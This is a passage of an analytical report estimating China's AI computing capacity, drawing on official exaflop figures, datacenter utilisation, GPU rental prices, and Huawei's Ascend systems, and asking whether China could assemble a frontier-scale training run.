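A figure in exaflops is meaningless without the precision of the numbers. English readers could easily miss the precision, which Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) omits. The Chinese transcript in China Electronics News and the ministry's written summary of the first quarter, carried by Huanqiu, both specify FP16, or 16-bit. The table converts 1,882 exaflops into H100s at FP16 and three other precisions, using Nvidia's specifications without sparsity.

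| Precision | One H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed for 1,882 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 950,000 |
| 16-bit, as the ministry states | 989 | 1.9 million |
| 32-bit, reduced-precision mode for AI | 495 | 3.8 million |
| 32-bit, ordinary | 67 | 28 million |

The last row is impossible, because it exceeds the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

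The ministry's figure is close to ChinaTalk's April count of 1.8 million H100e inside China. H100e uses 8-bit speeds, but the two figures are still comparable because the A100, the H20 and the Ascend chips have about the same speed relative to an H100 at either precision. The agreement may be partly luck, though, because it isn't clear whether the ministry's total includes smuggled chips, which make up about a quarter of ChinaTalk's count, or whether every operator reports speeds without sparsity.

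Inner Mongolia offers a better test, because satellite estimates exist for some of its largest sites. Trivium China puts the region's AI compute at 277 exaflops in May 2026, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and the VNET campus at that time add up to 164,000 H100 equivalents, or 59% of the regional total, which leaves a plausible amount for the other sites. If the official figure counted 8-bit operations, the whole region would have the equivalent of only 140,000 H100s, fewer than Epoch AI estimates for those two campuses.

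The reported computing capacity of Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger, is also plausible. Lian (2026) reports that the city has more than 125,000 petaflops, 96% of it for AI. At 16-bit precision, the AI share is equivalent to about 121,000 H100s, roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei campus in early June.

Older official totals are much harder to use. Officials put all of China's computing, including ordinary servers, at 246 exaflops in mid-2024. Yet Gu reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put the country's AI compute alone at 725.3 exaflops for 2024. AI compute is only part of the total, so the two figures must use different precisions. The official figure is probably 32-bit, since Hanso (2025) describes a national target of 300 exaflops in FP32 for 2025.

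China's 246 exaflops can't be converted into a number of AI chips. The total would equal 249,000 H100s if it were measured in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.7 million if it were measured in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but much of the real capacity was in ordinary processors that are useless for a frontier run.

The confusion continued in 2025. An article from the Digital China Summit (2025) reports 748 exaflops of AI compute in the first quarter, or 35% of the national total. That would make the total about 2,140 exaflops, nearly nine times the mid-2024 figure. Most likely, the 35% was calculated from 32-bit figures and the 748 exaflops is a 16-bit figure.

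The recent figures at least use the same precision, FP16. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaflops for June 2025, and Xinhua gives 2,185 for June 2026, a rise of 177%. The newer total is equivalent to 2.2 million H100s.

The timing of the growth is odd, though. The official figure rose by 5% in the second quarter of 2025 and then by a factor of 2.4 in the nine months to March 2026. The second increase is equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, which is almost everything China could have acquired in those nine months, based on the earlier estimates of Huawei's output and smuggling. Officials may have started counting datacenters that they had previously left out.

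The national total also combines facilities that differ greatly in their suitability for frontier training. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a government research institute, says that pre-training a large foundation model requires a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips. It considers centres with a few hundred petaflops, equivalent to a few hundred H100s, suitable for fine-tuning, inference and small models. It also found that some centres are used much more heavily than others.

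### Missing and hidden datacenters

Public datasets have improved quickly since the survey by Pilz and colleagues, which covered 10–20% of the world's capacity. When Epoch AI launched its datacenter database in late 2025, it reported covering 13 American sites and about 15% of global AI compute. By September 2026, the database covered 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, because nobody knows the world total precisely.

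These shares are for the whole world, and most of the sites are American. Horinger, Zhangbei and the VNET campus together have about 236,000 H100e, less than 7% of what the Institute for Progress estimates is inside China. Most of the rest is probably in places nobody has studied. Epoch AI generally includes sites that will reach about 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and warns that smaller sites could add up to a lot of compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes it harder for others to extend the work.

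Epoch AI finds most datacenters through announcements, news reports, company documents and social media, then measures them with satellite images. A military datacenter might produce none of those leads. Analysts would then have to search a large country for unusual cooling equipment, and in China the substation may be indoors, where satellites can't see it. There are no published tests of how often these methods would find a datacenter whose owner wanted to hide it.

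A site large enough for a frontier run would still be difficult to hide from anyone looking in the right area. Completing a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days takes about 146,000 H100e, which would need roughly 310 MW with Horinger's hardware or 125 MW with Blackwells. Disguising the buildings wouldn't help much. Huawei's complex in Guizhou looks like a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge, but Taipei Times (2026) reports that it gives off a constant low hum. The heat would also show up in thermal images. Epoch AI sometimes takes such images from drones, though it doesn't do so over Chinese military bases.

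A datacenter could hide some of its heat by releasing it into water. The Chinese company HiCloud runs a 24 MW datacenter under the sea off Shanghai, according to ITnews. With Horinger's hardware, a site that size would have about 11,000 H100e, so a run like Grok 4's would need 13 such sites. Amazon's standard datacenters have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

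The easiest way to hide chips may be to put them in a known datacenter. China had 14.45 million standard racks in use in March 2026, according to the ministry. Chinese statistics conventionally count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so these racks represent about 36 GW, several times what the country's AI chips need. Upgrading a datacenter for AI often requires new cooling, which is how Epoch AI noticed the upgrade at Zhangbei. In December 2025 it could see snow in the fans of some new chillers there, a sign that they weren't running yet. But if a building already has the right cooling, satellite images can't show whether a job there is commercial or military, and Epoch AI often doesn't know who uses the American sites it has measured.

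A hidden datacenter also needs chips. If they came from Huawei's production or from legal imports, the supply estimates already include them, and finding the building would only show where they are. But the number of smuggled chips is so uncertain that the chips in a few large undiscovered sites would fit within Epoch AI's interval.

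## How much of China's AI capacity is idle?

A government could train a frontier model more easily if many of the chips already in the country were unused. The press has reported half-empty Chinese datacenters since 2024, but by late 2026 it was also reporting a severe shortage of AI chips. Much of the confusion comes from the word "idle", which covers several largely unrelated conditions.

### What idle can mean

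Empty rack space is the easiest kind of idle capacity to measure, but it contains no idle chips because no computers have been installed there. Equipment filled 71.4% of China's rack space at the end of June 2026, leaving 28.6% empty, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026), which takes the 71.4% figure from Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School. Rates vary widely by region, and *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that only seven provinces exceed 75%.

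Other chips are idle because they haven't been installed yet. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) describes graphics cards that owners had never taken out of their boxes. In September 2026, a trader was clearing an order of about 300 H100 servers, or 2,400 chips, from a bonded warehouse in Hong Kong, where large numbers of H200s had also been waiting. Chips like these sit unused for weeks or months, though most will probably end up in a datacenter.

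An installed chip may be idle because it has no customer or because its owner needs it only part of the time. A training cluster can stand unused between runs, and chips that answer users' requests are lightly used in the middle of the night. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, some operators use the same chips for training and inference and shift them between the two as demand changes.

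Finally, a chip in the middle of a job spends much of its time waiting for data. The Academy's industry survey found that a training efficiency of 40–50% counted as good. This waste isn't spare capacity, because a new job on the same chip would waste about as much, and the formula for training compute already accounts for it.

One cluster's published records show how far apart these measures can be. University of Chicago's *Utilization* page reports that the machines were working and available 94.6% of the time, and that the scheduling software assigned 77.7% of those available hours to users, or 73.5% of all the hours the installed chips could have worked. The software doesn't track whether an assigned chip was busy. If the jobs ran at 40% of peak speed, the cluster delivered about 29% of its theoretical compute, and a newspaper could report either 73.5% or 29% as its "utilization".

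A country can therefore have half-empty buildings and no spare chips, or full racks of chips that nobody rents.

### Where the best-known figures come from

The most repeated claim is that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity was unused. Caiwei Chen reported it in MIT Technology Review in March 2025, and AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) was among the articles that passed it on. Chen's sources included contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server maker, but she took the percentage from Chinese news outlets.

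The "up to 80%" figure is a maximum, and it covers only capacity added during the building boom. If half of a region's capacity were new, 80% of that half were unused, and the older half were fully used, 40% of the total would be idle. The figure also doesn't distinguish empty datacenter space from installed chips without customers. It is decent evidence that many new projects were in trouble in early 2025, but poor evidence of how much of the country's total stock of chips was idle then or is idle now.

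An even lower figure, under 5% use, is for central processing units (ordinary processors), not AI chips. *Tech war* (Pan, 2024), an article about a glut of AI datacenters, cites it from a report on cloud computing by China's State Information Centre. The figure covers "privately-held servers", which probably means servers that organizations run for themselves. Deloitte (2024), in a report written with Alibaba, also puts use at under 5% for private clouds, and at about 40% for public clouds, which rent computing to many customers.

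Alibaba sells public cloud services, so it has an interest in making private servers look wasteful. But the figure is believable, because an office server needs enough capacity for its busiest hour and does very little the rest of the day. Low server use is also not unique to China. The Deloitte report describes American government servers that ran at 5% before a datacenter closure programme raised some of them above 65%.

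*Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026), an article in The Strategist, on the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), gives a third figure of 20–30%. This applies to the least-used datacenters in western China and is not a national average. The figure may be older, since TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* gave the same range in July 2025, in an account of a government plan to sell leftover capacity on ordinary processors.

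The Strategist compares the 20–30% with an official goal of at least 60%. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, an opinion piece, describes the goal as getting 60% of datacenters online. Officials probably meant rack occupancy, since that is the figure they publish. If so, the country as a whole has passed the target, and The Strategist may be comparing how heavily computers are used (20–30%) with how much rack space they fill (60%).

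Some centres report heavy use. The China Academy says that Ningbo's AI supercomputing centre has run at over 80% utilisation since it opened in January 2023, and that a small centre in Lichuan passed 80% within three months. The Academy presents both as successes for others to copy, so they are no more typical than the worst cases in the west. It says that centres built by local governments and state-owned companies do worst, but doesn't give their share of China's compute. Without that share, we can't estimate a national average from these examples.

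### Why some datacenters have so few customers

Much of the construction had little to do with demand for computing. Investors and local governments announced more than 500 datacenter projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone. Officials wanted growth and investment in their districts. Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, warned in April 2024 that many places were building to suit equipment suppliers' sales plans. *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that some companies never meant to earn money from computing. They used AI projects to get cheap land, loans or subsidized green power, and in some cases sold the electricity back to the grid at a profit.

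The number of expected customers then fell. According to Sixth Tone, only about a tenth of the 144 companies that registered large language models with the Chinese authorities in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training after DeepSeek released R1. The others mostly adapted existing models, which takes far less compute.

Location added to the idle capacity. A national programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing encouraged datacenters in provinces with cheap power and cool weather, far from most users. According to The Strategist, some of these areas lacked the fibre-optic cables to move large amounts of data quickly, and operators struggled to find skilled staff. Services that need immediate responses stayed in the east. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, told Pan that some state-backed centres were also too small for mainstream customers.

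Distance matters much less for training, because no user is waiting for each answer. A remote centre that fails as a business could still help a government train a model if the centre had good chips.

The available hardware often doesn't suit what customers need. Government-backed projects were under pressure to buy Chinese hardware, and engineers find it hard to combine chips from several Chinese brands, especially in clusters of more than 10,000 chips. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that Chinese chips worked only with certain models, so customers who wanted to use a foreign model needed Nvidia hardware. In November 2026, Study Times was still reporting that some local centres had bought low- and mid-range chips that couldn't keep up with new models.

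Datacentres that use Chinese chips can still run well. China Mobile's cluster in Harbin has about 18,000 Chinese chips, and the China Academy describes it as running efficiently. Its stated capacity is 6.93 exaflops, equal to about 7,000 H100s if that figure is for 16-bit operations.

Operators also need skill. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cites Chinese press investigations that found datacenter companies unable to carry out complex AI work. Wang Yue, who studies datacenters at the China Academy, says the same hardware can produce very different amounts of useful compute. The amount depends largely on how engineers divide a job among the chips, manage network congestion and recover from failures. A customer who has tried a badly run cluster has good reason to go elsewhere.

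### ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate

Nobody has published a measurement of how heavily China's AI chips are used. The closest figure is ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, but its agreement with the supply-side count depends almost entirely on assumptions about how much capacity is idle.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference running at an average moment | Sum of all uses | 237,000 |
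| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips set aside for training | 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed base | Inference plus training, before rounding | 558,000 |
| All chips owned | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The largest part of the 237,000 is business use of AI models, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk starts from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organizations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At an assumed 800,000 tokens per H100 per hour, those minimums would take the full capacity of about 41,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then adds a rough guess for other American providers and assumes that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. A figure of 50,000 for China implies 125,000 for the United States, so the rough guess accounts for about two-thirds of the American total.

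ChinaTalk estimates that surveillance, military and industrial uses take up another 45,000 H100e, and it has the least confidence in this number. Recommendation systems use 30,000, and the 300 million people who use AI only occasionally use 1,000 in total.

To estimate the compute used for training, ChinaTalk starts with the 2.79 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50%, because it assumes Chinese developers understate their compute. It then allows for several runs a year at five large companies, fewer at ten smaller ones, and work by the state and military. The total, including video models, self-driving cars and failed experiments, is 298 million H100e-hours a year. ChinaTalk assumes that training clusters run four months a year at 80% utilization, or 2,336 hours per chip.

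The 55% in the table is for chips that serve users, and allows for quiet nights, capacity held back for sudden peaks and time spent waiting for memory. ChinaTalk considers 40–70% plausible. The 20% is fleet utilization, the share of all chips owned that are doing any work at a given moment, with a plausible range of 10–30%. China would have 5.6 million H100e at 10% utilization and 1.9 million at 30%.

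ChinaTalk bases both ranges on conversations with experts and what it calls the common wisdom. If that wisdom comes from press reports of datacenters running at 20–30% of capacity, it may partly reflect figures for ordinary processors.

### Does the estimate count idleness twice?

ChinaTalk estimates the size of the whole fleet by dividing a number of chips by fleet utilization, the share of chips at work. That calculation should start with the number of chips at work, but ChinaTalk's number also includes idle chips. About 194,000 of the 431,000 H100e installed for inference are idle at an average moment, and the 128,000 for training are idle eight months of the year.

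The 298 million hours of training, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, are equivalent to about 34,000 H100e running continuously. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives an average load of about 271,000 H100e. That is just under 10% of the fleet of 2.8 million, so ChinaTalk's central result implies half the fleet utilization it assumes.

| Fleet utilization | Total from 558,000 H100e | Total from 271,000 H100e |
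|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Delays in shipping and installation can't account for 80% of the fleet, so the original result can't be defended by treating the 20% as the share of chips in service. ChinaTalk does mention chips that are in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. But CoreWeave needed only roughly three months before new chips earned money, and the compute inside China grew by about 80% in a year. At that rate, chips acquired in the past three months make up about 14% of the total. Even a six-month delay would affect only about a quarter of the fleet.

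Without the double counting, the demand-side estimate is about 1.4 million H100e, half the supply-side count. So either 90% of China's chips were idle at any given moment, or ChinaTalk missed a lot of the work those chips were doing.

The second explanation is more likely. At 40% efficiency, 298 million H100-hours produce about 4.2e26 FLOP, slightly less than xAI used for Grok 4 alone. China's companies, universities and army laboratories very likely did more training than that in a year between them. By ChinaTalk's own count, Chinese companies were also renting about a million H100e abroad, which at $2 an hour each would cost nearly $18 billion a year. They would be unlikely to pay that much if most of their own chips were idle.

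If the actual workload was twice ChinaTalk's figure, a fleet of 2.8 million H100e would have been about 19% busy, close to the original assumption. Nobody knows the workload to within a factor of two, so the data are consistent with a fleet that is 10% busy, 20% busy or busier.

### Surplus and shortage at the same time

By late 2026, Chinese companies were acting as if chips were very scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts the year's supply at up to 3.5 million chips and demand at well over 5 million. Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba is seeking similar long-term leases. Moonshot, one of the smaller developers, was discussing clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwells in Europe, and under one proposal it would pay 30–50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. A B300 rack that costs about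 $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China.

Some of this evidence exaggerates the shortage. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to order more than they need, which may explain why Chinese customers have asked for 6 million of one Nvidia workstation card when Nvidia can reportedly make 3 million in 2027. The price of the B300 rack also includes a premium for the risk of breaking export law. But companies are also paying for large leases abroad, which are stronger evidence of a shortage than orders or executives' complaints.

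China can have a surplus and a shortage of computing power at the same time because customers can't use just any chip. Zheng Zheng, a deputy general manager at a Shanghai network company, distinguishes mismatches in chip type, timing and location, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Yicai, relayed by the Russian news agency Prime. SemiAnalysis told The Korea Times that older datacenters often can't take AI servers because their racks were designed for much less power, and that converting them is expensive. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* defines compute scarcity in China as limited access to *leading* chips, so by that definition China can be short of compute even if it has plenty of weak chips.

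Demand has also grown since the reports of a glut. Wallstreetcn described it as lukewarm in 2024, but ChinaTalk notes that the world's use of AI tokens has been growing about fivefold a year. If Chinese inference grew that fast in 2026, the computing power it needs would rise from 237,000 H100e to about 1.2 million. At 55% utilization, supplying that would take nearly 2.2 million H100e, compared with the Institute for Progress's October total of 4.6 million for everything China could use, including rented chips. The real increase is probably smaller, because better software reduces the number of chips needed per token, but the spare capacity of early 2025 could easily have been used up by now.

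### What rental prices show

Rental prices are the best current evidence, since owners with idle chips should be cutting their rents. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a company that tracks commodity prices, now publishes rents for AI servers. The table uses prices from SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* and *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026). The Nvidia servers each have eight chips.

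| Chip | Monthly rent per server (yuan) | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 132,000 in October | Up 3% on an earlier offer |
| H100 | 82,500 on average in September | Rising |
| H800 | 69,000 in September | Down 9% since August |
| Ascend 910C | 66,000 in September | First price recorded |
| A100 | 39,000 on average in October | Up 4% |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 32,000 in October | At the bottom of its range |
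| Ascend 910B | 15,000–20,000 in September | Flat or slightly up |

In early September, a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month lease, about 21% above the later average, but found none. Another customer, who wanted 16 servers, had raised its offer to 90,000 yuan, compared with the 71,000 a similar customer bid in July. SMM concluded that finding machines had become a bigger obstacle than paying for them.

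The rising A100 rents are especially informative because Nvidia released that chip in 2020, and in a general glut customers would abandon such old hardware first. Rents have also risen outside China. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites an index of B300 rental prices that rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. It then slipped to $7.19 as Asian datacenters that had counted on Chinese customers looked for American ones.

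H800 rents fell, though, while H100 rents rose. SMM thinks customers are moving to stronger models, and the H800's slower links may be part of the reason. Rents for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia adapted for China, were low because supply had increased.

Most of these prices are offers, and SMM warns that many are hard to compare because contract lengths differ. They also cover only chips that someone is willing to rent out. The index excludes chips that ByteDance keeps for its own use, however little it uses them, and a company with a five-year lease pays for its servers whether or not they're busy. The market therefore shows that few good Nvidia chips were available to new customers in the autumn of 2026, but not how heavily the chips already owned or leased were being used.

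Records of actual bookings are rarer. The city of Wuxi runs a platform that pools 3,555 petaflops from 20 datacenters, equal to about 3,600 H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations. The China Academy reported in November 2025 that the platform had served 17 companies and done 24 million yuan of business. At the H100 rents of September 2026, that would pay for less than three weeks of the pool's compute. Bookings through the platform were small for its size, but the chips may have been used much more than this suggests, because the datacenters presumably have other customers who book directly and their chips probably rent for less than H100s.

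Idle chips are therefore most likely to be in local state-backed centres with Chinese or older hardware, but the amounts on offer there are modest. The largest group of Chinese chips SMM had seen for rent was a cluster of 158 servers with Ascend 910Cs, in September 2026. If each server has eight chips, the cluster equals about 1,000 H100e, and a run the size of Grok 4's would need more than 140 such clusters for 100 days.

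## Could idle and scattered chips be joined into one training run?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks China could train a frontier model with the chips it already has. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2026 (*Jensen Huang*), he said AI is a parallel computing problem and asked why China couldn't put "4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free".

Training splits into pieces that many chips can work on at once, so two chips at half the speed can in principle replace one. This takes more electricity and floor space, and China has plenty of both. Huang says it has empty datacenters with the power already connected. He considers the chips China can make roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which he says trained most of today's models. He also thinks Huawei can link them, because it is a networking company.

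Huang also argues that a rival with a tenth of America's compute can still train one dangerous model if a tenth is enough, and he believes China has already passed that threshold. Dwarkesh Patel replied that total compute determines who trains such a model first and how many copies they can run. That is true, but it doesn't answer Huang's claim that China has enough compute to train one.

Huang wants to sell chips to China, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he probably also knows better than any outside estimator what his customers train on. He said Anthropic used a "fairly mundane amount" of capacity for Mythos, but the one public guess is 200,000 H100s or more. He also said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang tries to have it both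 ways, claiming that Nvidia's chips are far better and that China can already make all the chips it needs.

The most detailed reply is ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. It compares two hypothetical countries, each with 2 million H100e of compute. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best in a handful of tightly connected datacenters. The other has 7 million, mostly old or weak, and even its 50,000 best chips are spread over several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first country can train the next generation of models. But the second country's chips are both weak and scattered, and the example doesn't show which problem prevents it from training those models. Engineers have made more progress on one of these problems than on the other.

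### What chips send each other

Each copy of a large model is spread across a group of chips, which exchange partial results at every layer and need the fastest links available to do so. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips also send each token to whichever chips hold the parameters it needs. Many groups work at once on different text. At the end of each step, the groups average the corrections they have calculated, called gradients, and every copy makes the same change to its parameters.

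Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, each group has 128 chips, and each step covers 16 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a step takes 3.84e19 FLOP. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about an H100's speed at 40% efficiency, 12,800 chips finish the calculation in 7.5 seconds. Each chip handles 3.1 billion parameters, whose gradients take up 6.25 gigabytes. With the usual averaging method, each chip sends about twice that amount of data, which takes 0.25 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes per second.

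| Cluster | Calculating | Exchanging gradients | Share of time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,800 fast chips | 7.5 s | 0.25 s | 97% |
| 128,000 fast chips | 0.75 s | 0.25 s | 75% |
| 128,000 chips, each a tenth as fast | 7.5 s | 0.25 s | 97% |
| The same slow chips with links a tenth as fast | 7.5 s | 2.5 s | 75% |

In the second row, ten times as many chips share the same work, but each still has to send as much data as before. The developer could put more text into each step, though beyond a certain size larger steps teach the model little more. The third row is Huang's case, which holds if somebody pays for ten times as many links and switches. Slow chips then lose no more time to the exchange than fast ones.

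Real losses can be lower than these because engineers can run much of the exchange while the chips are calculating. They can also be higher because the example leaves out the heavier traffic inside each group, and chips with little memory make the groups larger.

The important measure is therefore how fast a chip's links are compared with its arithmetic, and Huawei's newer systems do well on it. A chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 can send 0.4 terabytes per second to the others, according to Epoch AI, and one in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack can send 0.9. The Blackwell chip is three times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, going by the table in Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. So the Huawei chip has about a third more link speed for each calculation. Huawei's chips do worse outside these systems. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper on a model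 that the company trained, describes Huawei's Ascend chips as having a lot of arithmetic speed for their links and memory. Huawei's engineers chose the model's dimensions to suit the chips.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, also limits some steps of training, including the update of the parameters. It matters much more when a model generates text, because the chip must read a large part of the model for every token. Huawei's 910C reads 3.2 terabytes per second and a Blackwell B200 reads 8, so this gap is also smaller than the gap in arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk rates the 910C slightly below Nvidia's H20 for training, which is hard to reconcile with the 910C being about five times as fast at arithmetic.

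### More chips, more breakdowns

Using more chips also means more failures, however good the links are. Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,000 H100s, stopped about once every 2.8 hours. Matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take 146,000 H100s. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, that run would stop every 18 minutes. If each stop wasted ten minutes, Meta's cluster would lose 6% of its time and the larger one about 35%.

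American developers have trained on far more than 16,000 chips, so engineers can reduce these losses. They save progress more often, keep spare servers ready and keep the rest of the cluster running when a machine breaks. But a country that replaces each chip with four weaker ones has four times as many chips that can break, and Blablová and Rahman describe Chinese chips as prone to defects.

### Huawei's large systems

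Huawei compensates for its weak chips by connecting more of them at full speed. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. It uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia designed a similar system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

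CloudMatrix is faster than Nvidia's 72-chip rack and has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. It uses much more power, but that matters little in China, so Huang is right on that point.

The successor is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Huawei announced it with 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, but its product sheet lists a maximum of 1,024. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) also previewed a system with 1,024 chips. For the larger systems, the table multiplies the speed and power of one cabinet from the product sheet, so it leaves out any separate switch cabinets.

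| System | Chips | 16-bit speed (petaflops) | H100s with the same peak speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 | 303 | 0.56 MW |
| Atlas 950, one cabinet | 64 | 31 | 31 | 0.1 MW |
| Atlas 950, as listed | 1,024 | 498 | 503 | 1.6 MW |
| Atlas 950, as announced | 8,192 | 3,980 | 4,025 | 12.8 MW |

On these figures, the new system needs about 70% more power than the old one for the same 16-bit calculation. Its advantage is in 8-bit training, which the 950DT supports directly at nearly twice the speed. A developer that can't train reliably with 8-bit numbers gains little arithmetic speed from the newer chip.

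Even in the announced version, Huawei's 8,192 chips can't all exchange data at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI explains that the chips in Nvidia's rack and in CloudMatrix can. Huawei connects 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod and eight pods through another layer of switches, so traffic between distant chips has to share the upper layers. The headline speed of 1 terabyte per second is how fast a chip can send data into the network. Data may arrive at the other end more slowly, and Huawei doesn't publish measurements of that speed. The 1,024-chip version on the product sheet appears to be one pod, without the top layer.

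A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 290 of these pods, joined by a slower network, for 100 days at 40% efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* describes a plan for one such cluster with 524 exaflops of 8-bit compute, which it calls a "brute force approach". At about 1 petaflop per chip, the cluster would need 524,000 chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026.

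TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that customers have installed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C. If each has 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 in total, well over half of the 910Cs Huawei had made by the end of 2025. The next system will connect 4,096 Ascend 960s, which are about twice as fast as the 950. Huawei has brought the first 960s forward to early 2027.

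Outsiders have tested very little of this. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, ran small programs on a single Ascend 950PR to time its memory and work out how its cores are arranged, but tests on one chip can't show how thousands behave together. They found that Huawei sells the 950 in many variants, with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory, because so few chips meet the full specification. That would complicate pooling them, since in a synchronized run the fast chips wait for the slow ones. DeepSeek's testing put the 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the 76% its specifications suggest.

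The newest hardware also has almost no track record. The first cluster of Ascend 950DTs started operating only in mid-November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost about $150 million and serves foreign customers.

### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Until recently, hardly anyone trained large models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware for more than 90% of the 130 language models in their data, which covers releases from 2017 to 2024. Huawei had trained some models on Ascend by mid-2025, but its published runs used only several thousand chips.

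Huawei reported 30% efficiency for one of these, Pangu Ultra, on roughly 6,000 chips. That is at the bottom of the 30–50% range typical of large runs elsewhere, even though Huawei had tuned the model and the software for its own hardware. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) claims a 35% relative improvement for a different model, which would raise a run at 20% efficiency to 27%.

The largest claim comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) checks whether the numbers are consistent. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 1.0e25 FLOP. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something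 similar.

Cunningham assumes 30% efficiency while the cluster is running. His estimate of about 1.7 million chip-days implies that the cluster made progress about 60% of the time and lost the rest to failures, restarts and delays. On these figures, the run would have taken 33 days. Meituan says it never had to return the model to an earlier saved version, but it hasn't published the duration, the efficiency or the failure rate. Nobody outside the company can confirm Meituan's account, though it is consistent with what is known about the hardware.

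LongCat is good evidence that a Chinese company can keep tens of thousands of domestic chips working on one model. It is much weaker evidence that a company could match a frontier run with those chips, because LongCat's 1.0e25 FLOP is a fiftieth of what Grok 4 took. Under the same assumptions, Meituan's cluster would need more than four and a half years for a run the size of Grok 4's.

Completing the training run in 100 days would take about 430,000 910Cs, assuming 30% efficiency and 60% productive time. That is 70% of all the 910Cs Huawei had made by the end of 2025, or about 40% of the total by the end of 2026 if Epoch AI's forecast is right. Nobody has published a run on close to that many Ascend chips, and the assumed efficiency and productive time might not hold at seventy times the size of Huawei's own test.

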